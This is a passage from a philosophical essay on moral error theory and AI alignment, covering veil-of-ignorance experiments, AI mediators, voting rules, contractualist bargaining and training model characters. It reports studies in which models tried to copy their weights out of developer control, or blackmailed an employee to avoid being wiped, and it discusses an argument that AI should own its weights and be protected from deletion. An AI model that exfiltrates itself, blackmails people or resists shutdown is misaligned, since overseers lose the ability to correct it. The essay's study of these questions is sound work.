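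An error theorist can easily accept the doubt about knowledge, since she thinks there is no true moral theory to know. The objection to domination is harder for her because it sounds like a moral claim. She can say that hardly anyone wants to be dominated, and that she doesn't want to dominate anyone. Gabriel also says that some preferences shouldn't count because they are unethical, and he accepts his interviewer's example of the serial killer Ted Bundy. The error theorist can exclude Bundy's preferences too, but only because she and nearly everyone else want protection from people like him.

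Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop the proposal by criticizing two common targets for AI systems, which are to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives a system enough guidance when several people are involved, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behavior to those it affects. The job reference is an example of the first problem. Helpfulness favors writing the letter as requested, honesty favors leaving the claim out, and what counts as harmless depends on whether one considers the friend or the other applicant. Gabriel and Keeling want fair processes to produce the missing principles.

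*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares letting affected people set the alignment target with deferring to experts on norms. If error theory is true, no expert knows more moral truths than anyone else, though a philosopher may still be better than most people at spotting an inconsistency.

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle disagreement. If two people disagree about whether the cinema is open, the system should treat their opinions as evidence, which is an *epistemic* solution. If one wants to go skiing and the other wants to go snorkeling, there is no fact about which is better, so the system should look for a *compromise*. The third way is a *moral* solution, which applies a moral theory or principle and may ignore what the people involved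 think. Robinson finds moral disagreement especially hard because it isn't obvious which kind of solution it calls for.

She counts hypothetical agreement as a moral solution, because a rule that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance may match nobody's actual view. Appealing to hypothetical agreement can also start a new disagreement. Suppose someone claims that people behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that minimize total harm and give passengers no special protection. Others can dispute whether people would choose this, or whether that choice matters, given that most people might prefer a car that protects its passengers.

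Robinson assumes that there are moral truths and sets error theory aside. If error theory is true, epistemic solutions still work for factual questions, such as whether employers read references, but not for moral ones. Compromise is then the most natural approach, but it is less simple than in the case of skiing and snorkeling. Robinson imagines a couple who disagree about whether they should give their vacation money to charity. Both want to go on vacation if and only if it is morally permissible. According to error theory, nothing is morally permissible or impermissible, so a system can't give the couple what they want by finding out whether the vacation is permissible. It would have to ask what they would want if they gave up their moral beliefs, which they may not know.

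### Choosing AI principles behind a veil

Even for purely selfish people, the veil doesn't determine which principle to choose. Suppose four people have fields that will yield 2, 6, 10 and 14 trees, and an AI assistant can add either 4 trees to the poorest field or 10 to the richest. Helping the poorest field raises the smallest harvest from 2 to 6 and the average to 9. Helping the richest leaves the smallest at 2 but raises the average to 10.5. Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the highest average. Both choices are consistent and reflect different attitudes to risk.

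Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with a similar task. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and gave each person one of four fields, some with far more trees than others. Participants earned a bonus for each tree in their harvest. They believed they were playing with three other people, who were actually bots. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

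| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst off, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic task | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Live game with a moving avatar | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The larger studies give better estimates than the first, whose result is compatible with odds ratios from 2.7 to 37.6.

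After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The researchers were most interested in participants who would now lose by keeping their original choice. In the second study, among such participants who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, the figures were 29% and 33%. This suggests that people who choose behind a veil to help the worst off hold to that choice fairly firmly, although the extra round was imaginary and they lost nothing by keeping it.

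In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for at most 2.5%. People may have come up with these explanations after choosing, but the results don't fit well with Rawls's picture of self-interested choosers. The veil seems to have prompted people to apply beliefs about fairness that they already had. When the experimenters removed the words "most disadvantaged" in the fifth study, they no longer found a clear effect on choices.

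An error theorist thinks those beliefs are untrue, so the experiment doesn't show how to get principles without moral premises. She can still use the method if she wants principles that people won't abandon as soon as their circumstances change. A developer could ask people to choose rules for reference letters without telling them which role they would have, then train a model with a grader that scores its responses against those rules. Weidinger and colleagues recruited UK residents for their first three studies and offered only two principles, so people elsewhere, or people with more options, might choose differently.

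### AI mediators and written constitutions

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which the researchers built. Participants write down their opinions on a social or political issue. A language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and a reward model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. The participants criticize the result, and the system revises it. According to an account of the same study, the aim is to maximize the group's approval ratings.

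The study's 5,734 participants rated the system's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased than those of human mediators, and the participants' views often moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the AI statements took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority, and that more than 56% preferred them. That is a modest lead, but human mediators would struggle to serve thousands of people at once.

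The Habermas Machine may not carry out Habermas's idea. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never said people should organize discussion around reaching consensus. A system that maximizes approval may find a statement everyone likes without anyone having answered an argument. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine also doesn't inform participants. A group that wrongly believes employers ignore references may endorse a statement based on that mistake.

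*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. This should suit an error theorist, because people can reach common ground without agreeing on any moral truth. But such agreement may be too vague to train on. Almost everyone could accept that assistants should help people write strong references without misleading employers about anything important, and then disagree about whether supervising a team of five is important.

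Participants also have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but the agreement is then between the representatives, and a participant who never followed the discussion may reject the result.

In *collective constitutional AI*, people write principles for the AI system itself. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on a constitution based on the proposals with broad support. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates AI constitutions partly by their fairness and consensus, drawing on Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. By that standard, approval from a thousand Americans isn't enough for a constitution that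 applies to employers in India.

Voting on principles separately can also produce a constitution that nobody could follow. Suppose three people vote on the user's three inconsistent attitudes to falsehoods as principles, and each rejects a different one. Each voter is consistent, and every principle passes by two votes to one, but the resulting constitution contradicts itself about the false claim.

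### How the voting rule decides

A developer could avoid this by having people vote on the responses instead of the principles, but she would then face the cycle among Ana, Ben and Carla. From best to worst, Ana ranks the responses requested letter, corrected letter, refusal; Ben ranks them corrected letter, refusal, requested letter; and Carla ranks them refusal, requested letter, corrected letter. Each response therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

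Suppose they vote on two responses and then put the winner against the remaining one:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested or corrected | Requested | Requested or refusal | Refusal |
| Corrected or refusal | Corrected | Corrected or requested | Requested |
| Refusal or requested | Refusal | Refusal or corrected | Corrected |

The response introduced last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Ana can also get a result she prefers by voting against her favorite, the requested letter. If the first vote is between the requested and corrected letters and she votes for the corrected one, it wins that vote and then beats the refusal, which she likes least. Her vote is therefore poor evidence of what she values.

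Other rules don't help these three, because each response is ranked first by one person, second by another and third by the other. With more people, different rules can produce different winners. Suppose 40 of 100 users rank the responses as Ana does, 35 as Ben does and 25 as Carla does. The majorities still form a cycle. If the developer trains the assistant to give the response with the most first choices, it will write the letter as requested, which 40 users rank first. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, the corrected letter wins with 110 points, against 105 for the requested letter and 85 for refusal. If users vote first between the two letters and then between the winner and refusal, refusal wins by 60 to 40.

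The users' views are the same in each of these results, so those views don't determine a result until someone chooses a voting rule. The developer might want a rule that voters find easy to understand, or one that makes it hard to gain by voting insincerely.

Discussion can sometimes remove the cycle. Carla ranks the corrected letter last because she dislikes assistants that change what people ask for. If the others persuaded her that a corrected letter is better than a false one, her order would become refusal, corrected letter, requested letter. The corrected letter would then beat each alternative by two votes to one, so it would win under any agenda. But she may have good reasons for her original order, and discussion may not change it.

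### Simulated bargains

Gathering everyone whom an assistant's letter might affect would be impractical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that a system should estimate what those people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when the stakes are higher. It can apply a rule in ordinary cases. In unusual ones, it can simulate a negotiation or ask what would happen if everyone did the same. In important new cases, it may have to bring actual people together. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author, and other colleagues had previously argued that an assistant's standards should fit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in them should be able to agree to them.

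For Levine and colleagues, the ideal agreement is the arrangement with the highest Nash product, an economists' term for the gains of everyone affected multiplied together. Each person's gain is the improvement over what would happen without an agreement. A system should choose the method with the highest expected product, after a deduction for the computing time and other resources it uses.

The result depends heavily on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose that, on invented scales, the corrected letter is worth 4 to the user and 3 to the employer, the letter as requested is worth 6 to the user and −1 to the employer, and refusal is worth 0 to both. If the assistant would otherwise refuse, the product of the two parties' gains from the corrected letter is 12, while the requested letter makes the employer worse off and so can't be part of a mutually beneficial agreement. Now suppose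 the user would otherwise write the false letter herself. Compared with that, the corrected letter leaves her 2 worse off and refusal leaves her 6 worse off. She has no reason to accept either, so her willingness to lie lets her block both.

This is a serious problem if the aim is fairness, but someone who only wants a stable arrangement may accept it. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin recommend a version based on impartial deliberation, which would limit the advantage of people who can do well without an agreement. The dilemma about moral content applies here too, because an error theorist who prefers impartiality can't say that bargaining from strength is wrong.

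Levine and colleagues tested their proposal by prompting language models. In 120 easy cases, following a rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer. In 120 hard ones, everyone would benefit if the AI broke a rule, for example by opening a protected file when its owner couldn't be reached. Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated negotiations were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models that first chose a method fell in between, using less text on easy cases than on hard ones.

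Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a simulated bargain would recommend, so the near-perfect score shows only that models can use the method. The people involved might still reject the results. In the hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit even the person it normally protects, whereas the employer gains nothing from the false claim.

Levine and colleagues suggest several ways to train models on such bargains. In one, AI debaters each represent a different stakeholder and argue until they reach an outcome, which a human committee accepts or rejects. Developers then train the assistant on the accepted outcomes. What the assistant learns would depend a lot on the committee's judgment, much as it now depends on raters' judgments.

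Marcos-Vidal and colleagues turn Scanlon's test into a formal procedure. A program records how far an action promotes or violates each person's values and drops the effects that fall below that person's threshold. Each remaining reason becomes an argument for or against the action. The program compares individual arguments and ignores how many there are, as Scanlon requires. But if the friend's need supports the false claim and the other applicant's loss opposes it, the program needs a ranking of the two arguments by strength. Someone has to supply that ranking or a rule for working it out, and an error theorist can't say that either reflects the reasons' moral weight.

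### Who counts as a party

The Nash product calculation left out the other applicant. If a truthful letter improves the friend's chances, it makes the other applicant worse off than a refusal would, perhaps by 1. Then no agreement about this letter can benefit all three unless someone compensates her. A general policy might still benefit everyone, since she may need a reference herself next year. So the answer depends on who is a party and on whether they are agreeing about one letter or a rule for all letters. Robinson sets aside who counts and how much weight each person should get.

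Future people can't bargain with us or punish us, so a contract for mutual benefit gives us little reason to include them. A veil of ignorance that hides which generation the chooser belongs to would protect future people better. But today's choices affect who will be born, so a designer has to decide whether the chooser might turn out to be someone who never exists. If so, she may favor a larger population just to improve her chances of existing.

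Animals can't accept or reject principles, though a human trustee could object for them. If Rawls's veil of ignorance also hid the choosers' species, they would care a great deal about factory farms, because any of them might be a hen. But Rawls described the choosers as free and equal persons, which excludes hens. An error theorist thinks no moral fact settles whether to include hens. Caring about hens gives someone a reason to include them, but a person who cares only about people can consistently exclude them.

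AI systems might also be parties to the agreement. In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), Sekatskaya argues that developers can't control advanced AI indefinitely, because a system that expects them to change or delete it has a reason to hide its goals. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that gives such systems legal personhood. Deleting one would be a crime, and each would own its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, AI systems would pay taxes, bear legal liability and contribute to science and the economy.

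Sekatskaya argues that AI systems would have practical reasons to keep this agreement. A war would put their survival at risk, they would depend on people for electricity and chips, and other AI systems would help stop one that tried to take over. An error theorist can accept these as hypothetical reasons. But these reasons may weaken once AI systems can run power stations and factories without people, and several systems could cooperate against humans instead of policing one another. Sekatskaya accepts that the agreement guarantees nothing, but argues that continued attempts at control would be worse.

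Part of her evidence comes from a 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights out of the developer's control 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when researchers hadn't told it about a new training objective. This is some evidence that a model can act as though it wants to keep its present values. It doesn't settle whether such a model should be a party to an agreement, since many things that act to preserve themselves, including bacteria, don't belong in one.

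AI parties also raise a problem that human parties mostly don't, because developers decide what the AIs value. A company could train a system to accept almost any terms and then report its consent. Sekatskaya leaves open which systems should qualify and how to count them when they can be copied. Suppose 100 people vote 60 to 40 against allowing false claims in references. If the company then registers 50 copies of an assistant that Nadia trained to be loyal to users, and they all vote to allow false claims, the result becomes 90 to 60 in favor. A vote can't settle whether those copies count as fifty parties, one or none, because people would first have to decide whether the copies may vote in it.

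## Moral fictionalism and training on written characters

Contractualists, constructivists and philosophers who appeal to idealized people all look for something to replace moral truth. Moral fictionalists keep using moral language without looking for a replacement. A fictionalist still says that lying is wrong and lets this guide what she does, but she doesn't believe it. Similarly, most people will say that Hamlet was Danish without believing that he existed.

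Moral fictionalism can be either a claim about how people already use moral language or a proposal about how they should. Mark Kalderon makes the first kind of claim. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism*, he thinks that people who make moral claims are aiming to meet some norm other than truth. Part of his evidence is that people who disagree about abortion rarely feel any duty to re-examine the question, whereas two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe each have a reason to check their work.

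The encyclopedia describes one objection, that Kalderon puts an implausible gap between what moral sentences mean and what people use them to do. He also seems to misdescribe most speakers. Someone who says that Hamlet was Danish will readily admit that he never existed, but someone who says that cruelty is wrong will usually insist that it really is. Error theorists have another reason to reject Kalderon's view, because if people never believed moral claims, they haven't made the mistake that error theorists attribute to them.

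In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce argues for error theory and attributes people's tendency to see demands in the world that aren't there to natural selection. He suggests that people may still be able to carry on with morality as a "useful fiction", a view called moral fictionalism. According to Hussain's *The Return of Moral Fictionalism*, David Lewis wrote on the book's dust cover that moral fictionalism was "an idea whose time has come". Joyce returned to the view in a sequel, *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024).

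### Accepting a story without believing it

Joyce proposes an attitude he calls *nondoxastic acceptance*, which means treating a claim as true in thought and action without believing it. He compares it to getting caught up in a film, as Morris (2025) explains in *Morality*, a review of the sequel. A woman watching a horror film may grip her seat and hope the hero locks the door. She knows the whole time that there is no monster and would say so if asked, but she isn't thinking about it.

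Similarly, a fictionalist denies that anything is wrong when she discusses metaethics, but in ordinary life she doesn't attend to this opinion. If she finds a lost wallet, she thinks keeping it would be wrong, feels uncomfortable at the idea, and hands the wallet in. Joyce claims that her attitude has all the emotional, motivational and practical advantages of a moral belief.

Joyce expects the fiction to save people from endless deliberation, show others that they share their society's values, and protect them from weakness of will (acting against their own better judgment). Nolan (2012), in *Moral fictionalism*, also lists resistance to harmful temptations among the benefits fictionalists hope for. Morris points out that the first two benefits are worth having only if the society's norms are good, so he thinks most of Joyce's case depends on self-control.

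The argument about self-control starts from the fact that honesty usually serves a person's interests in the long run. People are willing to hire and lend money to a man who returns lost wallets. But suppose he finds a wallet containing £400 on an empty street. If he considers only his interests, he can easily persuade himself that keeping one wallet won't affect his reputation, and he may persuade himself again next week, when somebody is watching. The thought that keeping the wallet would be *wrong* rules out this calculation, because a moral demand is supposed to apply whatever he wants. If Joyce is right, the man does better by his own standards when he accepts this thought than when he calculates each time, even though the thought is untrue.

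### Temptation, belief and the choice of a story

Morris doubts that the story will still influence the man when he is tempted. In his clearer moments the man knows that nothing is really morally wrong, and £400 gives him a strong incentive to remember it. Similarly, a horror film stops being frightening once the viewer reminds herself that she is watching actors.

Joyce could reply that people often stick to rules they know they invented. A woman saving for a house may tell herself that she can't touch her savings, although no bank or law forbids it and one withdrawal would hardly matter. She sticks to the rule because she has stopped asking whether to follow it.

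But Joyce also says fictionalists have an advantage over believers, because they can change the story when it no longer serves them. Morris thinks this advantage undermines the other one, because if the man knows he may revise any rule that stops being useful, he won't experience the rule as an absolute demand. The saver deals with this by reviewing her budget every January and not while she is shopping, and a fictionalist could likewise revise his story only when nothing tempts him. That seems a good answer for people who can keep to it. But the tempted person also decides when a review is due, and he may well decide one is due when he finds a full wallet on an empty street.

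Another worry is that acceptance is just belief under another name. If the fictionalist feels, reasons and acts exactly as a believer does, it is hard to see how she differs from one. Joyce can reply that in a metaethics seminar she would deny that moral claims are true. This difference is real but small, and the comparison with film makes it look larger than it is. The woman in the cinema shows that she doesn't believe in the monster by not calling the police, whereas the fictionalist hands in the wallet just as a believer would. Outside the seminar, she differs little from someone who follows Jonas Olson's advice to go on believing moral claims.

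I don't think this defeats fictionalism, because a small difference may be all Joyce needs. He wants people to get the benefits of moral belief without holding false beliefs, and there is a reasonable case that someone who sincerely denies a claim whenever she considers it carefully doesn't believe it. But the small difference does mean that the two objections are in tension, because the more firmly someone keeps to the story when tempted, the more she seems to believe it.

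Error theorists also have to choose which moral story to tell, and they can't choose by truth because they think none is true. Joyce would choose by usefulness, and he assumes morality is useful on the whole. Morris thinks Joyce needs evidence for this, and cites a 2016 study by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee, who found that people and countries that put more emphasis on morality in daily life tend to approve more of violence. Seven of the ten countries with the most emphasis on morality had above-average approval of violence, while eight of the ten with the least had below-average approval.

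This is rather weak evidence that morality does harm. People in a country with a recent civil war might talk more about right and wrong, and also approve more of violence, without either causing the other. Morris also suggests that morality may be responsible for as many as a billion deaths in war, because large wars depend on moral arguments. But this counts every death in war against morality and leaves out everyone who is alive because somebody thought killing them would be wrong. Morris is right, though, that morality's defenders can't take for granted that it isn't harmful overall, which is all he claims to have shown.

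Joyce answers that he is advising a population of error theorists, who would keep only the parts of morality that do good. Morris replies that error theorists actually live among people who believe in morality, and that by acting as if they believe in it too, they strengthen their neighbors' harmful moral beliefs as well as the good ones.

Even a population of error theorists would have to ask whom their moral fiction should benefit. A strict story about property would suit people who own a lot, while one about sharing would suit people who don't. Keeping the story people already know is the most natural choice, but it doesn't settle the question because people tell different stories. As Morris notes, they used moral arguments both to end slavery and to defend it. A fictionalist can prefer the arguments against slavery, but her choice is contingent on what she cares about and isn't determined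 by the fiction.

### Training a character into a model

A fictionalist developer could write a character who treats lying and cruelty as wrong, then train an assistant to speak and act as that character would. Nobody seems to have proposed basing AI training on fictionalism, and the companies that train models on written descriptions don't present their methods as fictionalist. Those methods still give some idea of what a fictionalist's plan would involve.

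In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested describing chatbots as role-playing. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can continue a text in the voice of a pirate or a doctor, and the helpful assistant is another role. This description lets people discuss what the character believes or wants without claiming that the model believes or wants anything.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, to have the character set out in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Rather than simply asking the model to follow the document, Kutasov and colleagues change the model itself, in stages, so that it acts in character without the document in its prompt.

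The researchers begin with a model that has learned only to predict ordinary text, and train it further on documents about the character. Claude writes these documents. It lists about a hundred kinds, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divides each kind into subtypes, and then drafts and revises documents of each subtype. One subtype is a French podcast whose hosts are skeptical about AI progress. Some of the documents criticize the constitution, because the researchers want the collection to be as varied as real public discussion. Others are short stories in which an AI behaves as the constitution describes, and the narrator often describes the AI's reasons and feelings as well as its actions.

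Next they train the model on conversations in which an assistant answers in character, and finally they use reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. They suspect that a model treats documents as a source of facts, but that when it learns from conversations in which an assistant describes itself, it may learn instead that assistants make up such descriptions.

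### Which effects carried over

Kutasov and colleagues tested the results with fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. It can blackmail him, accept being wiped, or look for a legitimate way to object. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

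An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, quite often acted unethically. Most of its safety training had consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when it had to act on its own, it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In one set of tests, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model was already following a bad fiction.

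They then trained versions of the same model on different data. A token is a piece of text, often a short word.

| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehavior in three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
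| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI does the same thing in the first two kinds of training data, but it gives better reasons in the second. The last kind is the most surprising, because the AI faces no dilemma itself and only talks. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to go without human approval, and the assistant helps him think it through without choosing a number for him. For each conversation, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, so having the assistant discuss dilemmas wasn't enough on its own.

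A low score on these dilemmas might mean only that the model has learned to handle these particular dilemmas, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test hardly improved the audit results. The model trained on advice got the best overall score, even though it had seen far less text. Training on the documents and stories also improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

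The documents and stories also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of the stories were about ordinary awkward conversations. The researchers gave the characters good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism, but they don't know whether this mattered. Any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

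Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that carried over best, mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, and warned that their tests covered a limited range of failures. By December, Lindsey had newer cases to explain, including models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A developer who trains a character into a model can reasonably hope that it will affect situations the stories never mention, but has to check each time.

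### Weakness of will in an assistant

Joyce offers the moral fiction as a remedy for weakness of will, and it isn't obvious that AI systems have that problem. The man with the wallet knows what serves him in the long run but is tempted by the money. Before the extra training, the models that blackmailed Kyle described no such conflict in their written reasoning. One called blackmail "an ethical gray area", noted that its main task was to serve American interests, and concluded that it couldn't do so if Kyle wiped it. As far as its written reasoning shows, it reached a bad judgment and acted on it, rather than acting against its better judgment.

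After training on the advice data, a model in the same position considered blackmail, called it a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and chose to comply. This seems to fit Joyce's prediction, since the moral thought comes with resistance to the tempting option. But the training may have worked differently. The researchers say it filled a gap in what the model had learned about how to act, and their results don't show that it strengthened a resolve the model already had.

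The comparison also fails because the two fictions serve different people's interests. Joyce's fictionalist adopts a story to protect her own long-term interests. An assistant's character mainly protects the developer and the people the assistant deals with, so it is closer to a rule an employer makes for staff than to a promise someone makes to herself.

This difference helps with Morris's objection. In the human case, the person who may revise the rule is also the person it has to restrain. A company can revise its assistant's character after reading about what went wrong, but the assistant can't revise it during a conversation. Users will still argue that their case is an exception, but the assistant doesn't have to treat each argument as a reason to rewrite its character.

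How well this works may depend on which reasons the assistant learns. Suppose a developer teaches it to leave false claims out of job references because employers would otherwise stop trusting its letters. A user can reply that this employer will never find out. That reply is irrelevant if the assistant has instead learned that misleading the employer is wrong. An error theorist thinks only the practical reason could be real, but the moral reason may be better training data. Researchers could test this by writing the same advice twice, once with moral reasons and once with purely practical ones, and comparing how the resulting models behave under pressure.

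### Acceptance, belief and misleading users

Suppose a developer wants her assistant to accept that cruelty is wrong but not to believe it. In ordinary conversation, an assistant with either attitude would write "Yes, cruelty is wrong". Their answers should differ in a discussion of metaethics, where the assistant that only accepts the claim would deny that anything is wrong. But the developer can train that answer too, and then the denial shows only that the assistant has learned what to write in such discussions. Training on outputs rewards what a model writes, whatever state produced it, so it can't ensure that the model has one attitude and not the other. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar result about goals.

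Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what *Claude* thinks and when asked what *you* think. They infer that the model hasn't fully taken on the character, and they saw the same gap in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The two questions may just draw on different parts of the model's training, since the documents were about Claude, while "you" in ordinary text could be anyone. So the gap needn't mean that the model is describing a story it doesn't believe. The gap also concerns which character the model identifies with, and a fictionalist can identify completely with her character and still deny that moral claims are true.

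Inspecting a model's internal activity might eventually help more. Lindsey describes methods for doing this, which researchers want partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers might find a pattern that appears when a model treats a sentence as true but not when it continues a story. To confirm what the pattern meant, however, they would need some cases where they already knew which one the model was doing.

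Joyce thinks that fictionalists don't lie when they make moral claims, because they aren't asserting them. This is plausible among people who know about the fiction, just as an actor who shouts that the castle is on fire doesn't deceive his audience. But most people who ask an assistant whether cruelty is wrong believe in morality, and they will take "yes" as a sincere answer. Joyce's reply to Morris doesn't help, because an assistant's users aren't a population of error theorists. A developer who is an error theorist misleads users if she lets them think the assistant is reporting moral facts.

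The company could publish an explanation of how its assistant uses moral words, and train the assistant to give the same explanation to anyone who sincerely asks whether moral claims are true. Some users would then argue that if morality is a story, the assistant may as well write a false reference. The assistant could agree that morality is a story and still leave out the false claim, just as someone can explain that the rules of chess are arbitrary and still refuse to let you move your rook diagonally. But moral talk would probably lose some of its influence over users who had read the explanation, which is a drawback if that influence was the reason for keeping moral talk.

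### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI also trains its models toward a written target, the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave. The company published a new version in October 2026, built around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes it as a set of principles and rules for action, in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution.

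The foundation of OpenAI's Model Spec is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the other four values. A model should minimize harm by respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions. It should be honest and transparent about what it knows, what it is doing and what it is unsure of. It should support human agency by strengthening people's ability to understand things and choose for themselves. And it should act with care, including by paying attention to everyone affected and following social and professional norms. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI says that its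 models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

An error theorist can read all of this as a statement of what a company wants. OpenAI even gives a reason for not aiming directly at the good of humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers a chain of command, in which the Spec, developers and users direct the model, because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. An error theorist accepts contingent reasons of this kind. But OpenAI still chooses whose values count, because it decides who belongs in the chain and in what order.

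OpenAI also limits how far a model may idealize the people it helps. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company considers a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility and help her think it through, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

Mowshowitz thinks few people would object to the five values, but that they often conflict. He also thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The job reference is a harder case, because the five values conflict over it much as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness do. Honesty requires the model to be truthful about what the model itself knows and does, and it is at least debatable whether this covers a letter sent under the user's name. The five short descriptions don't settle what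 the model should do, so it has to rely on more detailed rules or on its training.

Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI cut back passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company classed as style guidance. A fictionalist should share some of this concern, because if Kutasov and colleagues are right that a model's broader character affects what it does in situations outside its training, traits that look like style may also affect its conduct.

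A written character doesn't fix every value an assistant expresses, however carefully its developers write it. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) makes this point about Claude's constitution, which can't anticipate everything that will come up in millions of conversations. Anthropic's researchers had earlier identified more than 3,000 values in Claude's responses. The paper uses 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages.

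### Two characters and one letter

Suppose Nadia and Tom, the developers who disagree about loyalty and honesty, each write a character for the assistant. Nadia's is Juno: "Juno takes the side of the person she is helping. She would rather stretch a fact than let down someone who is counting on her, and she never lectures." Tom's is Wren: "Wren writes every letter as if its reader were in the room. Wren is kind to the person asking, but never puts anything on paper that would mislead the person reading."

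Nadia and Tom each have a model write several thousand stories about their character. In one story, Juno helps a tenant tell his landlord that his large dog is small. In another, Wren helps the same tenant describe how well the dog behaves. Nadia and Tom then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of stories, along with conversations in which the character answers users.

When the user asks for the job reference, the first assistant writes that the user's friend supervised a team of five "with great patience". The second leaves this out, asks what the friend actually did, and writes that she trained two new colleagues. If the user asks whether it is wrong to put a false claim in a reference, the first replies that it would be wrong to abandon a friend who needs work. The second replies that the false claim is wrong because the employer will rely on the letter.

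The two assistants may resist pressure equally well. The first would stand by the letter and tell the user not to feel guilty if she had second thoughts and remarked that the other applicant has children to support. The second would still leave the claim out if she pleaded with it and promised that nobody would ever check. If resisting pressure is what makes a fiction useful, both fictions are useful, so Joyce's argument about self-control gives the company no reason to choose Wren over Juno, and the company has to choose by its own aims.

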